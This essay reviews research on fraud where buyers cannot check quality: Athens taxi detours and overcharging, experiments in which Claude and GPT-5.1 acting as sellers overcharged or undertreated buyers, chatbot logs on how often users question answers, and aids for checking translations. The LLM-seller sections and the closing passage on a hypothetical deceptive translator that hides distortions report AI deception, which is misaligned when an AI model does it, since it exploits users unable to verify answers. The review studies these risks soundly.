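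The owner will notice undertreatment when the car breaks down again, but may never discover the other two. Even an outside expert may struggle to prove overtreatment, because a cautious mechanic may replace a part early in good faith. Researchers who study garages or hospitals therefore have trouble telling fraud from legitimate variation.

Taxi rides largely avoid this problem. A driver can hardly mistake a passenger's destination, a needless detour doesn't benefit the passenger, and Greece sets taxi fares by a single national formula. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) used these features to measure fraud that ordinary passengers would struggle to detect.

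### Three passengers on one route

In each trial, three undercover passengers took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination, a minute or two apart. The "local" named the destination in Greek and said nothing more. The "non-local Greek" also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the address and said he did not know the city. The "foreigner" said the same thing in English.

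A Greek from another town may not know the streets of Athens but probably knows how taxi fares work, since fares are the same all over the country. A foreigner probably knows neither. Comparing the local with the non-local Greek therefore shows what happens when a passenger seems not to know the route. Comparing the non-local Greek with the foreigner shows what happens when the passenger also seems not to know how fares work.

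Five research assistants, rotating in groups of three, took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. Each carried a GPS logger that recorded the taxi's path. The researchers measured detours by comparing each ride with the shortest ride in its group of three, and measured overcharging by comparing the fare charged with what the recorded trip should have cost. A roundabout route charged at the correct fare counted as overtreatment but not overcharging.

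An earlier version of the paper (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes the drivers' incentives. In July 2010, a daytime ride cost €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre, with a separate charge per minute in slow traffic. The night rate was €1.16 per kilometre. On a typical 13-kilometre ride, a driver who wrongly applied the night rate could collect about €6.50 more without using extra fuel. Drivers kept the extra money, even if they leased the taxi.

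Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who said they did not know the city than with locals, whichever language the passengers spoke. Balafoutas, in *Don’t get taken for a ride*, describes these detours as about twice as long as those for locals on average. They were still modest, at roughly 5% of the distance, and cost passengers less than €1 on average.

Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers overcharged 23% of foreigners and 6% of Greek speakers, and that a false bill raised the price by about a quarter, or €3. The 2013 paper estimates that not knowing the tariff raised the chance of a manipulated bill by about 15 percentage points. But 77% of foreigners paid the correct fare, even though the driver would probably never see them again.

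The researchers could not observe the drivers' intentions, and any single detour might have been an honest mistake. The false bills are harder to explain that way. In the 2011 version, drivers overcharged on 19 of 174 rides, inventing surcharges on 12 and using the night rate in the daytime on 6. The longer routes did not save time either. Rides in that version took an average of 21 minutes and 17 seconds for locals and 22 minutes and 11 seconds for foreigners.

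### What drivers thought passengers could check

Balafoutas and colleagues attribute the pattern to the risk of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that a false bill earns a driver €3 and the passenger notices half the time. An argument, a fine or a guilty conscience will then deter the driver if it is worse than losing €6. If only one passenger in twenty would notice, it must be worse than losing €60. A driver might therefore treat two passengers differently.

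Drivers treated non-local Greeks like foreigners when choosing the route and like locals when writing the bill, as one would expect if drivers considered what each passenger could detect. If drivers had instead expected foreigners to have more trouble reporting fraud, or to be less likely to ride with them again, non-local Greeks should have fallen between locals and foreigners on both kinds of fraud.

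Hostility to foreigners could explain some of the overcharging. Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule this out, because the passengers who seemed not to know the tariff were also the only foreigners. Hostility to foreigners would not easily explain the detours, which were just as long for Greeks from out of town.

Legitimate variation may also have made detours easier for dishonest drivers to excuse. Honest drivers sometimes take a longer route to avoid traffic, so a driver accused of a detour can claim to have done the same, while a driver who invents a surcharge has no similar excuse. In the 2011 version, 45% of rides were at least 5% longer than the shortest possible route, but drivers overcharged on only 11%. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since some of the detours were probably innocent and the two kinds of fraud earn different amounts.

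These results support the earlier argument that deception becomes more tempting when listeners cannot check what they are told. A single sentence admitting ignorance was enough to change how drivers behaved. However, the experiment measured only the drivers' conduct. The passengers were research assistants playing a role, so it does not show whether real visitors would have become suspicious or followed the route on a map.

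The experiment also varied how much passengers seemed to know in general. A foreigner who doesn't know the tariff can't independently check the fare, but honest drivers would all charge the same fare for the same trip. The detours are closer to the problem AI users face, because honest drivers can choose different routes and a visitor doesn't know how much those routes should differ.

People may also fail to check because they have little reason to. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, report 256 more rides in Athens. Every passenger said in Greek that they were not from the city and asked for a receipt, but half added that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers overcharged 35.2% of the passengers who mentioned reimbursement and 22.7% of the others. Detours did not differ between the two groups, perhaps because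 a reimbursed passenger still minds losing time.

Both groups seemed equally able to check the fare, so the difference probably came from how much drivers expected them to care. Likewise, an AI user may accept a doubtful answer because someone else will bear the consequences of a mistake. Teaching that user how much honest answers vary would not solve the problem.

### Language models as sellers

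In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested whether the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) would exploit buyers in a standard credence-goods game. Four sellers each post one price for a cheap treatment and another for an expensive one. Four buyers each have a small or a big problem, with equal probability, but don't know which. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

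The seller learns which problem the buyer has, then chooses a treatment and a price. In one experiment with human buyers, Claude was instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. It posted a price of 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, then gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged them 5. The seller earned 3 per buyer. Buyers gained 5 if their problem was small and lost 5 if it was big, which averaged zero, so they would have done better to stay out. Buyers with a big problem found out that the treatment had failed, but buyers with a small problem couldn't tell from the outcome that they should have paid 3.

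Erlei also simulated markets in which Claude played both buyer and seller, and varied the seller's instructions and the market's rules. One rule made sellers charge the price of the treatment they actually gave. Another made them solve the buyer's problem, much as a taxi driver has to reach the destination.

| Seller's instructions | No rules | Must charge for the treatment given | Must solve the problem |
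|---|---|---|---|
| No stated objective | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Maximise own earnings | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Care only about fairness | Mostly honest | Undertreated half of big problems | Charged the honest price 98% of the time |
| Maximise the total earnings of buyer and seller | Mostly honest | Honest | Overcharged 92% of the time |

The last row shows that a well-meant instruction does not guarantee honesty. Undertreating a buyer reduces total earnings, so a seller with this objective avoids it. Overcharging moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total, so the instruction gives the seller no reason to avoid it.

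In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran similar simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including markets that lasted 16 rounds. Sellers with selfish instructions or no stated objective nearly always intended to undertreat buyers with a big problem. Instructing sellers to care about fairness or total earnings almost eliminated this, although those told to care about fairness often gave an expensive treatment when a cheap one would have worked.

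People are not always more honest than this. Erlei and Meub compare their results with an older experiment in which human sellers competed over 16 rounds, undertreating at a rate of 73% and overcharging at 79%. In Erlei's one-round market without rules, though, only 15 to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge. GPT-5.1's undertreatment rates were more extreme in both directions, close to either zero or 100% depending on its instructions.

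### How buyers responded

In Erlei's markets without rules to protect buyers, 66% of human buyers approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50% approached an AI seller. The gap disappeared when sellers had to solve the buyer's problem, and 77 or 78% of buyers took part in either case. The extra distrust of AI sellers was justified, since Claude had selfish instructions in this experiment.

In one condition, though, buyers seem to have relied on equal profits as a cue, which works better with human sellers. If sellers must charge for the treatment they give, and earn the same profit on both, they gain nothing by choosing the wrong one. After receiving 300 examples of choices from the human market, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, for a profit of 2 on either treatment. Buyers then approached it as often as they approached human sellers, but it gave everyone the cheap treatment, even though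 it had no financial reason to.

Knowing the seller's objective helped buyers more. In a further experiment with 610 buyers, most human sellers chose to delegate their decisions to Claude, and in some conditions sellers could also choose its objective. Without market rules, 53% of buyers chose a selfish model when they couldn't see its objective, partly because it offered lower prices. Only 11% did when they could see it. The earlier research on advice likewise found that people discounted recommendations from speakers they knew had selfish motives.

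Sellers had a reason to hide such motives. When every delegating seller had to use a selfish model, the average seller earned 1.9 if buyers could not see the model's objective and 1.1 if they could. Erlei's disclosures were always true. Erlei notes that in a real market every seller would want to announce a generous objective, so buyers could rely on these announcements only if someone enforced their accuracy.

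Erlei and Meub's results give some reason for caution about delegating the checking to another AI system, because their AI buyers focused mainly on prices and not on the sellers' incentives. In the 16-round markets, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered despite continued fraud. In one condition, buyers could recognise individual selfish sellers from round to round, yet kept returning to the market. Together, the four buyers earned an average of $55 over the game, when they could have made $102 by staying out.

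People also have difficulty adjusting their trust when they can't see how good an AI system is. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), participants delegated too little to AI when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial information about the systems led to better-targeted choices. The experiment studied hidden quality, not deception, but users need to know how common bad sources are to judge either.

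### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a taxi driver, an AI assistant earns no money by misleading a user, and most conversations have no equivalent of an invented surcharge. The selfishness in these experiments came mostly from instructions. Both models also cheated when they had no stated objective, but the rules of the game still defined success as earning money, and the prompts told the models to find a strategy and stay in character. So a model that exploits "Player B" in such a game may not mislead someone who asks about a painful knee.

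However, the company that operates an assistant may have commercial aims. It can earn more when a shopping assistant recommends certain products, and a service that charges by the length of its answers profits from needless text as a taxi driver profits from a detour. Erlei's experiments with human buyers resemble this arrangement, since the model's earnings went to a human seller. Training on human approval could have a similar effect.

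A hidden instruction in a popular AI assistant can also affect more people than a dishonest taxi driver can. Athens has about 14,000 taxis, and a visitor who meets a dishonest driver may well get an honest one next time. The hidden instruction could affect all the assistant's users at once, and they would then have no honest conversations with it to compare with the dishonest ones.

The AI experiments also never varied how knowledgeable the buyer seemed, which was the main comparison in Athens. They show that a model's honesty can depend on its objective, but not that it depends on what the model infers about the user's ability to check. An assistant could often make that inference, since people reveal how much they know by how they ask a question. Researchers could test whether it affects honesty by sending an assistant the same question with and without a sentence admitting ignorance, as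 the passengers did with the drivers.

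## Where chatbot users question answers and where they do not

Unlike the taxi experiment, chat logs record what real users wrote after reading an AI assistant's answer. They don't record whether the answer was wrong or deceptive, but they can still show whether people question an assistant less on tasks with many acceptable answers, as the argument about legitimate variation implies.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat holds publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to contribute them. The latest conversations are from October 2025, so the study does not cover the newest models.

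### How Biswas and Lin classified the replies

Biswas and Lin counted a pair only if the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the reply engaged with it. This left 368,644 pairs. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled each reply as accepting, checking or challenging. Suppose an assistant writes that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, whether or not Monday is correct. A user who moves on is accepting, even without expressing agreement.

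Scrutiny means visibly checking an answer (asking for support) or challenging it (disputing it). Users scrutinised 28.7% of the qualifying answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

To validate the model's labels, one person reviewed 200 replies from each category without seeing how the model had labelled them. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Some of the replies wrongly labelled as accepting may have been checks or challenges, in which case 28.7% is too low, but these figures do not show how many. No second person coded the same replies, so it is unclear how consistently people would distinguish checking from challenging.

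### Technical help, information seeking and writing

The result closest to the thesis comes from the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying answers. Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth of these in which users questioned the largest share of answers, at least 71% in each conversation. If topic made no difference, about 10% of the conversations on each topic would fall into this group.

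| Topic of the opening message | Conversations with heavy scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Technical help | 14.0% |
| Information seeking | 12.4% |
| Writing | 5.2% |

One would expect this pattern if legitimate variation weakens vigilance. There are many good ways to write a covering letter, so a user can put an unexpected sentence down to style, but an unexpected application deadline is harder to explain that way. However, the percentages are unadjusted, so differences in the users, the models or the length of the conversations may explain them. The topic labels also reflect only the first message, so a conversation that began with a letter and moved on to tax law still counts as writing.

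Lower stakes could also explain this pattern, since little may depend on the wording of a birthday message. People also check less when nobody holds them accountable. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one paid attention to the errors. But some writing, such as a job application, matters a great deal. The logs do not record the stakes, so a better test would compare important and unimportant writing tasks.

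Failures in technical work are often obvious. When a program crashes, the user needs no vigilance to notice and can paste the error message into the chat. This may well explain part of the figure for technical help. Heavy scrutiny was nearly as common in information seeking, but obvious failures explain much less of it there, because a false date looks just like a true one.

Users may also check answers outside the chat. Biswas and Lin could not see web searches, so they counted a user who looked up an answer and found it correct as accepting it. Such checks could explain the gap only if they were more common in writing than in the other two topics, or less likely to leave a trace. That is possible, because people can judge a draft just by reading it. But they probably search the web more often to confirm a fact than a paragraph, which would make the true gap wider than the observed one.

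Finally, the drafts may have contained fewer mistakes, or users who disliked a draft may have asked for another without disputing anything. Lower scrutiny is a sign of weaker vigilance only if the drafts contained as many mistakes as the answers users questioned more often.

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, reports a similar pattern with similar ambiguities. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the outputs may have looked finished, that factual precision may have mattered less, or that users may have tested the outputs elsewhere. Because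 the category mixes code with documents, the data cannot show whether the range of acceptable answers affected how often users checked facts or questioned Claude's reasoning.

### Differences between users

Topic explains at most a small part of how much users question answers. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer from the conversation's opening topic, the purpose of the request and how far the conversation had gone. The predictions scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some conversations contained far more questioning than others. These differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scrutiny, and adjusting for topic, model and answer length hardly reduced that share.

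One experiment suggests that whether people check a chatbot's answers may depend largely on the users themselves. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, including checks that chat logs miss. Checking depended mainly on attitudes participants already had, such as their general trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer. Some participants always checked and others never did.

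This is a problem for any account in which users respond to each surprising answer. The argument applies best to people who check only when something seems wrong. It applies less to people who never check, because they would not check even without legitimate variation as an excuse, and to people who always check, because they are protected even when a surprising answer is not a useful warning.

### Answers that mention authorities but give no source

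The answers in these logs seldom gave users an independent standard to check them against. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of qualifying answers invoked some authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The method for detecting appeals to authority was right in only about two-thirds of a small sample, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% could be too low, because the released records may omit links that users saw.

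A phrase like "research suggests" comes from the assistant, so it gives the user nothing to compare the claim with. Asking "Are you sure?" has the same limitation, because the same assistant answers. Many of the checks in the logs may therefore have had little chance of exposing a deceptive answer.

When an answer invoked an authority, users' ratio of checking to accepting was 18% higher, after adjusting for topic, model and other factors. Appeals to authority therefore did not seem to discourage users from questioning answers. Users also scrutinized answers with links more, but experiments on displaying sources would be needed to show whether the links were the reason.

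### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks that users make outside the chat. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

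These figures can be consistent with the chat logs, since someone who checks one answer in four is verifying selectively. But they probably overstate how careful people are. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. They recruited partly through their university, and a quarter of the participants were students. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

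One participant reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have greater consequences, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it. The last condition is the opposite of what a simple version of the thesis would predict, which is that users check an answer less when they are less able to judge it. People can notice that they don't know enough and check the answer for that reason.

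*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also offers some experimental evidence against the simple version. It found no statistically significant difference in how often people with and without prior knowledge of a claim agreed with the AI system. Depending on the explanation the system gave, people with no prior knowledge agreed with it 53% to 59% of the time, and people with some knowledge agreed 51% to 55% of the time.

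But users can be unsure of an answer and still know how much honest answers vary. A user who doesn't know a filing deadline still knows that there is only one and that looking it up will settle it. A user who receives odd advice about a covering letter may not know whether any source could show it to be wrong. The thesis is more plausible in the second case, which neither the survey nor the fact-checking study examined.

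Other survey responses fit the thesis better. One participant verified chatbot answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another relied on gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. People who check only when an answer surprises them will check less if they come to regard strange answers as normal.

### Fluent and helpful prose as a rival explanation

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes a different reason why users may fail to question AI systems. A person who explains a complex subject fluently has usually thought about it, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Its patience and apparent lack of self-interest are equally poor evidence of trustworthiness, because they take it no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the system really has them, but they do not indicate what they would in a person.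 On this account, users relax because the answer sounds like it comes from a trustworthy speaker, regardless of how much honest answers vary.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half the participants used a chatbot that added emojis, friendly remarks and the opening "Amazing question!" to its answers. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the participants who saw the same answers in a neutral style. Each question had one correct answer, so legitimate variation can't explain the difference.

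Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people without expert knowledge to rate short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without labels or other aids, participants gave polished fabrications an average of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fluency, but all their texts were fluent, so they cannot show that fluency was the cause. Participants may have failed to tell the texts apart simply because they had nothing to compare the claims with.

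*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these possibilities. Participants discussed science and logic questions with an assistant instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them false. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and participants showed no sign of telling the two apart. Having the correct answers as an independent standard therefore restored much of their vigilance, even though the assistant remained fluent.

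Feedback did not fully restore users' vigilance. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a final question they were unsure about. Participants also rated it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. Each question had one correct answer, so participants had difficulty telling error from deception even without legitimate variation.

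Fluency alone doesn't explain why heavy scrutiny in the chat logs was more than twice as common in technical help as in writing, because assistants write fluently about nearly everything. Within WildChat, users also scrutinised 34.8% of answers from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o but 20.1% from an older GPT-3.5 model, although the newer model's prose was presumably at least as polished. This comparison is weak, because the two models' users and tasks may have differed.

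Maynard expects fluency to matter most when users lack the knowledge to verify a claim and least when they know that the stakes are high. An account based on users' uncertainty about legitimate variation makes similar predictions, so finding that uninformed users check less would not show which account is right. An experiment would have to separately vary the quality of the prose and what users know about how much competent advice differs. All participants could receive advice about the same knee problem, either expected or surprising, in polished or clumsy prose. Half would first learn that competent doctors nearly always agree about such problems, and the rest would learn nothing about how much doctors differ.

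If fluency makes people less vigilant, polished prose should reduce scrutiny of expected and surprising advice alike, and learning the range of advice doctors give should change little. If uncertainty about that range makes them less vigilant, people who learn that doctors agree should question surprising advice more, even when it is well written, and expected advice no more than before. Both effects could also occur together. In the terms used earlier, fluency would mainly shift the criterion, while knowledge of the range would improve sensitivity.

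Maynard suggests testing the effect of fluency by adding hedges and hesitations to an assistant's answers. That would make it hard to separate the two explanations, because a hedge like "some doctors might disagree" makes the prose less assured, and the user also learns from it that honest answers vary. Clumsy grammar would make the prose less fluent without adding that information.

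## Translations into a language the user cannot read

An English speaker who asks an AI system for a Spanish translation often can't tell a good one from a bad one, and there is no single right answer to compare it with. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes a method for generating millions of acceptable translations, which its inventors applied to a test set of only 50 sentences.

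Suppose a doctor who knows no Spanish wants to give a patient the instruction "Take one tablet once a day". A system could produce any of these:

| Spanish translation | What it means |
|---|---|
| Tome una tableta una vez al día. | Take one tablet once a day. |
| Tómese un comprimido cada 24 horas. | Take one tablet every 24 hours. |
| Tome una tableta once veces al día. | Take one tablet eleven times a day. |

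The first two translations are both fine, although they share few words. The third could poison the patient, because "once" is Spanish for eleven. But to the doctor, the third looks more like the first than the second does, and it even contains a familiar word from the original.

Unlike the knee patient, who could see that Dr Ames's advice was unusual, this doctor has no warning, because a wrong translation is no more surprising than a right one. Several aids can make errors noticeable, but they may also flag harmless differences, so the user still needs some idea of how far a sound translation can depart from the original.

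### An experiment with four aids

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish to imagine passing COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The 72 participants in the analysis each saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. They decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, then saw one of four aids and decided again.

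Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review. Some of the safe ones contained small changes, such as a synonym or a different word order, while most of the others had alterations or omissions that changed the meaning.

The aids worked as follows:

- **Error highlights** coloured the Spanish words that a quality-estimation model had marked as faulty. Such models predict how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with.
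- **Explanations** were short assessments of the translation by the language model Llama 3.
- **Back-translation** showed the Spanish after Google Translate had turned it back into English.
- **Question-and-answer tables** listed questions about the English original. Llama 3 answered each question twice, from the original and from the back-translation, and colours showed whether the answers matched.

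| Aid | Correct decisions before the aid | Correct decisions after the aid | Flawed translations approved after the aid | Decisions that changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| Explanation | 63% | 69% | 32% | 13% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 38% | 7% |
| Question-and-answer table | 66% | 77% | 31% | 8% |

The fourth column shows overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. Ki and colleagues use the word for the changes in the last column. Before seeing any aid, participants approved 49% of the flawed translations, about the rate expected from guessing.

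Every aid except error highlights significantly improved accuracy. The group with question-and-answer tables did best, but it had also been the most accurate beforehand. Back-translation improved accuracy by about as much, and the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Only 18 people used each aid. No group took a second look without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

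People approved almost as few flawed translations with explanations as with the tables. But they also rejected 29% of the safe translations with explanations, compared with 15% with the tables. Sensitivity, roughly calculated from these averages, was 0.6 without an aid, 0.8 with highlights, 1.0 with explanations, 1.2 with back-translation and 1.5 with the tables.

The two most successful aids both turned the Spanish into English, where users already know how much wording can vary without changing the meaning. An English speaker can see that "every 24 hours" means the same as "once a day" and that "eleven times a day" does not. If uncertainty about legitimate variation weakens vigilance, these aids should help by reducing that uncertainty. But they would also help simply by showing users what the translation meant, and the experiment did not vary what participants knew about how sound translations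 can differ.

### How back-translation fails

In back-translation, a system translates the original, the same or another system translates the result back, and the user compares the two texts in their own language. Any difference may come from either step, so the return step can make a good translation look bad. For example, it might turn "Tómese un comprimido cada 24 horas" into "Have a pill every 24 hours", and a doctor checking the translation would have to decide whether the change matters.

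*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives some idea of how often such differences are false alarms. It tested back-translation on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, in a sample chosen to contain many risky ones. Flagging the fifth of the sample that changed most in back-translation caught 67% of the major errors, but only 23% of the flagged translations had one. Some of the others may have had smaller errors, and a person could probably dismiss many harmless differences that an automatic wording comparison would flag.

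The return step can also repair an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper about checking multilingual manuals for farm equipment, cites early research in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect. *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that text left in English by mistake also came back perfectly. If a system left the word "once" untranslated in the doctor's instruction, it might write "Tome una tableta once al día". A tool such as Google Translate could return "Take one tablet once a day", while the patient might read "once" as the Spanish word for eleven.

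Back-translation may be more reliable for comparing systems than for checking a single sentence, which is what the doctor needs to do. *M-GATE* (2026) cites recent research in which round-trip scores agreed strongly with human preferences among the most advanced language models. But *INVAR-Agri* reports that earlier round-trip scores tracked human ratings of whole systems well and were poor indicators of the quality of single sentences.

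Back-translation can expose dangerous errors. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google Translate's versions of 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions. Thirty-five saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw a label based on a quality-estimation score. One sentence prescribed two antibiotics, one to be taken twice a day and the other four times. Bilingual physicians had judged its translation highly risky. In the back-translation group, 94% correctly refused to give it to patients, compared with 53% of those who saw the label.

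Yet the labels improved the physicians' overall scores, which combined accuracy with confidence, and back-translation did not. Physicians with labels were better at recognising adequate translations. Back-translation seems to have made physicians suspicious of both good and bad translations, perhaps because they couldn't tell which oddities came from translating the text back.

Ki and colleagues later found a clear overall benefit from back-translation, but they studied lay people, Spanish and mostly artificial errors, so it is hard to say why the results differ. An earlier study of 52 users, described in *INVAR-Agri*, found that back-translation raised users' confidence but not the quality of their translations.

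### Trusting another model's verdict

Users who rely on a quality score, highlight or explanation have to trust a second model, whose judgement they can't check either. In the physicians' experiment, bilingual experts had judged nine translations at least moderately risky. For two of these, physicians saw the quality-estimation model's best label, which meant that the translation was consistent in meaning with the original.

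Participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment noticed the problem to different degrees. One called the highlights useless because they did not show what the Spanish words meant. Another, who found the explanations helpful, said, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." On average, participants rated the explanations as helpful as back-translation, but back-translation improved their decisions more.

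Ki and colleagues used a version of xCOMET for their highlights. *North Small Translate* (2026), a developer's paper on a translation model, reports that older evaluation tools such as xCOMET no longer match human judgements well and that the strongest general-purpose models do better. A newer model might therefore have produced more useful highlights.

But newer evaluators differ in how readily they report errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was best at detecting major errors and Claude Opus 4.6 was most precise in the errors it reported. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged more than twice as many errors per passage as a human annotator. A user who sees three highlighted phrases may not know whether the translation is bad or the evaluator is strict. To interpret the warning, the user would need to know how often that evaluator flags good translations, which is much the same problem as before.

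Question-and-answer tables leave more of the judgement to the user. For the tablet instruction, a model might generate the question "How often should the patient take the tablet?" The answer from the original is "once a day" and the answer from the back-translation of the dangerous version is "eleven times a day", so the colours show a mismatch. The colours would also mark "every 24 hours" as a mismatch, because the software compared wording, not meaning, but the doctor could see that the difference is harmless. One participant found the colours useful when one answer was "mild" and the other was "severe".

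This check can miss an error that none of the questions cover. Ki and colleagues' tables had fewer than three questions per sentence on average, so parts of a sentence could go unchecked. The tables also relied on back-translation, so an error that disappears when the text is translated back will not appear in the answers.

### Reading a translation without help

People often use translations without any of these aids. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., who could read English but mostly knew little or no Spanish. To help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum, visitors read her Spanish messages with English translations and chose the picture that matched each message. Two of the translations contained errors. In one message, she had stepped on letters from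 many languages, but the translation told the reader to "write" them, which pointed to the wrong picture.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not fluent mistranslations. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, although other English speakers had spotted the awkward English when the researchers tested the materials. Perhaps these visitors expected translations to sound odd and made allowances, as children did for verb errors by foreign speakers. The study did not test this explanation, and because only 63 visitors had no Spanish, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

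Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who couldn't read Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not assess them, not because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident in their choices. After a mistranslation led them to the wrong picture, visitors more often reported comparing the two texts, but this did not help those who couldn't read Spanish, so a person can be suspicious of a translation and still have no useful way to act on that suspicion.

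Even people who can read both texts may not notice what a translation has lost. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system had translated English passages into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared the results themselves, with one version that was easy to read and another that kept more of the original. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher, at 5.85 out of 7 against 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.23 and 5.21, although the easy version had lost much more of the content.

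Back-translation may therefore help more with a short dosage instruction than with a difficult contract. The evidence is limited because Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind, collected ratings of the two versions at different times, and asked only about overall quality. Some participants may have noticed the missing content and preferred the clearer text anyway.

Users can also test a system on phrases they already understand. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) reports that users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu tried its translation feature on text whose meaning they knew. Users can judge those translations for themselves, but good results don't guarantee that the system will translate the next sentence well, especially in another language.

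### Current systems and less common languages

How much users lose by not checking depends on how often translations contain serious errors. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had professional translators grade 148 passages from a Seattle children's hospital. The graders did not know whether a person or AI had translated each one. The AI translations came from a Microsoft system built specifically for translation.

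| Language | AI translations with errors that could affect care | Professional translations with such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one harmful error, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube referred to a "test tube". The graders considered "excessive sleeping" for "lethargy" much less serious and its effect on care unclear. A parent who trusted the system after good experiences in Spanish would have badly overestimated its Somali.

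Newer systems are better, but the gap between languages remains. *North Small Translate* describes one widely used translation test as mostly solved by the best systems. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 on round trips through languages with plentiful training text and 75 on round trips through African and South American languages with little. The next-best model scored 44 on the second group. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), which covers medical texts in Tetun, a language of East Timor, human translations averaged 4.53 for accuracy and a language model's averaged 4.18.

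### Deliberate distortions

These experiments show how a deliberate distortion could go unnoticed, although none of them involved a deceptive translation system. Ki and colleagues' participants approved nearly a third of the flawed translations even with the most effective aid, and many of the flaws were small changes that a deceiver might make.

A deceptive system could choose changes that the user's checks would miss. Some of these changes would also be easy to excuse. For example, a system that turned "you must see a doctor" into "you may want to see a doctor" could claim the new wording was just more polite.

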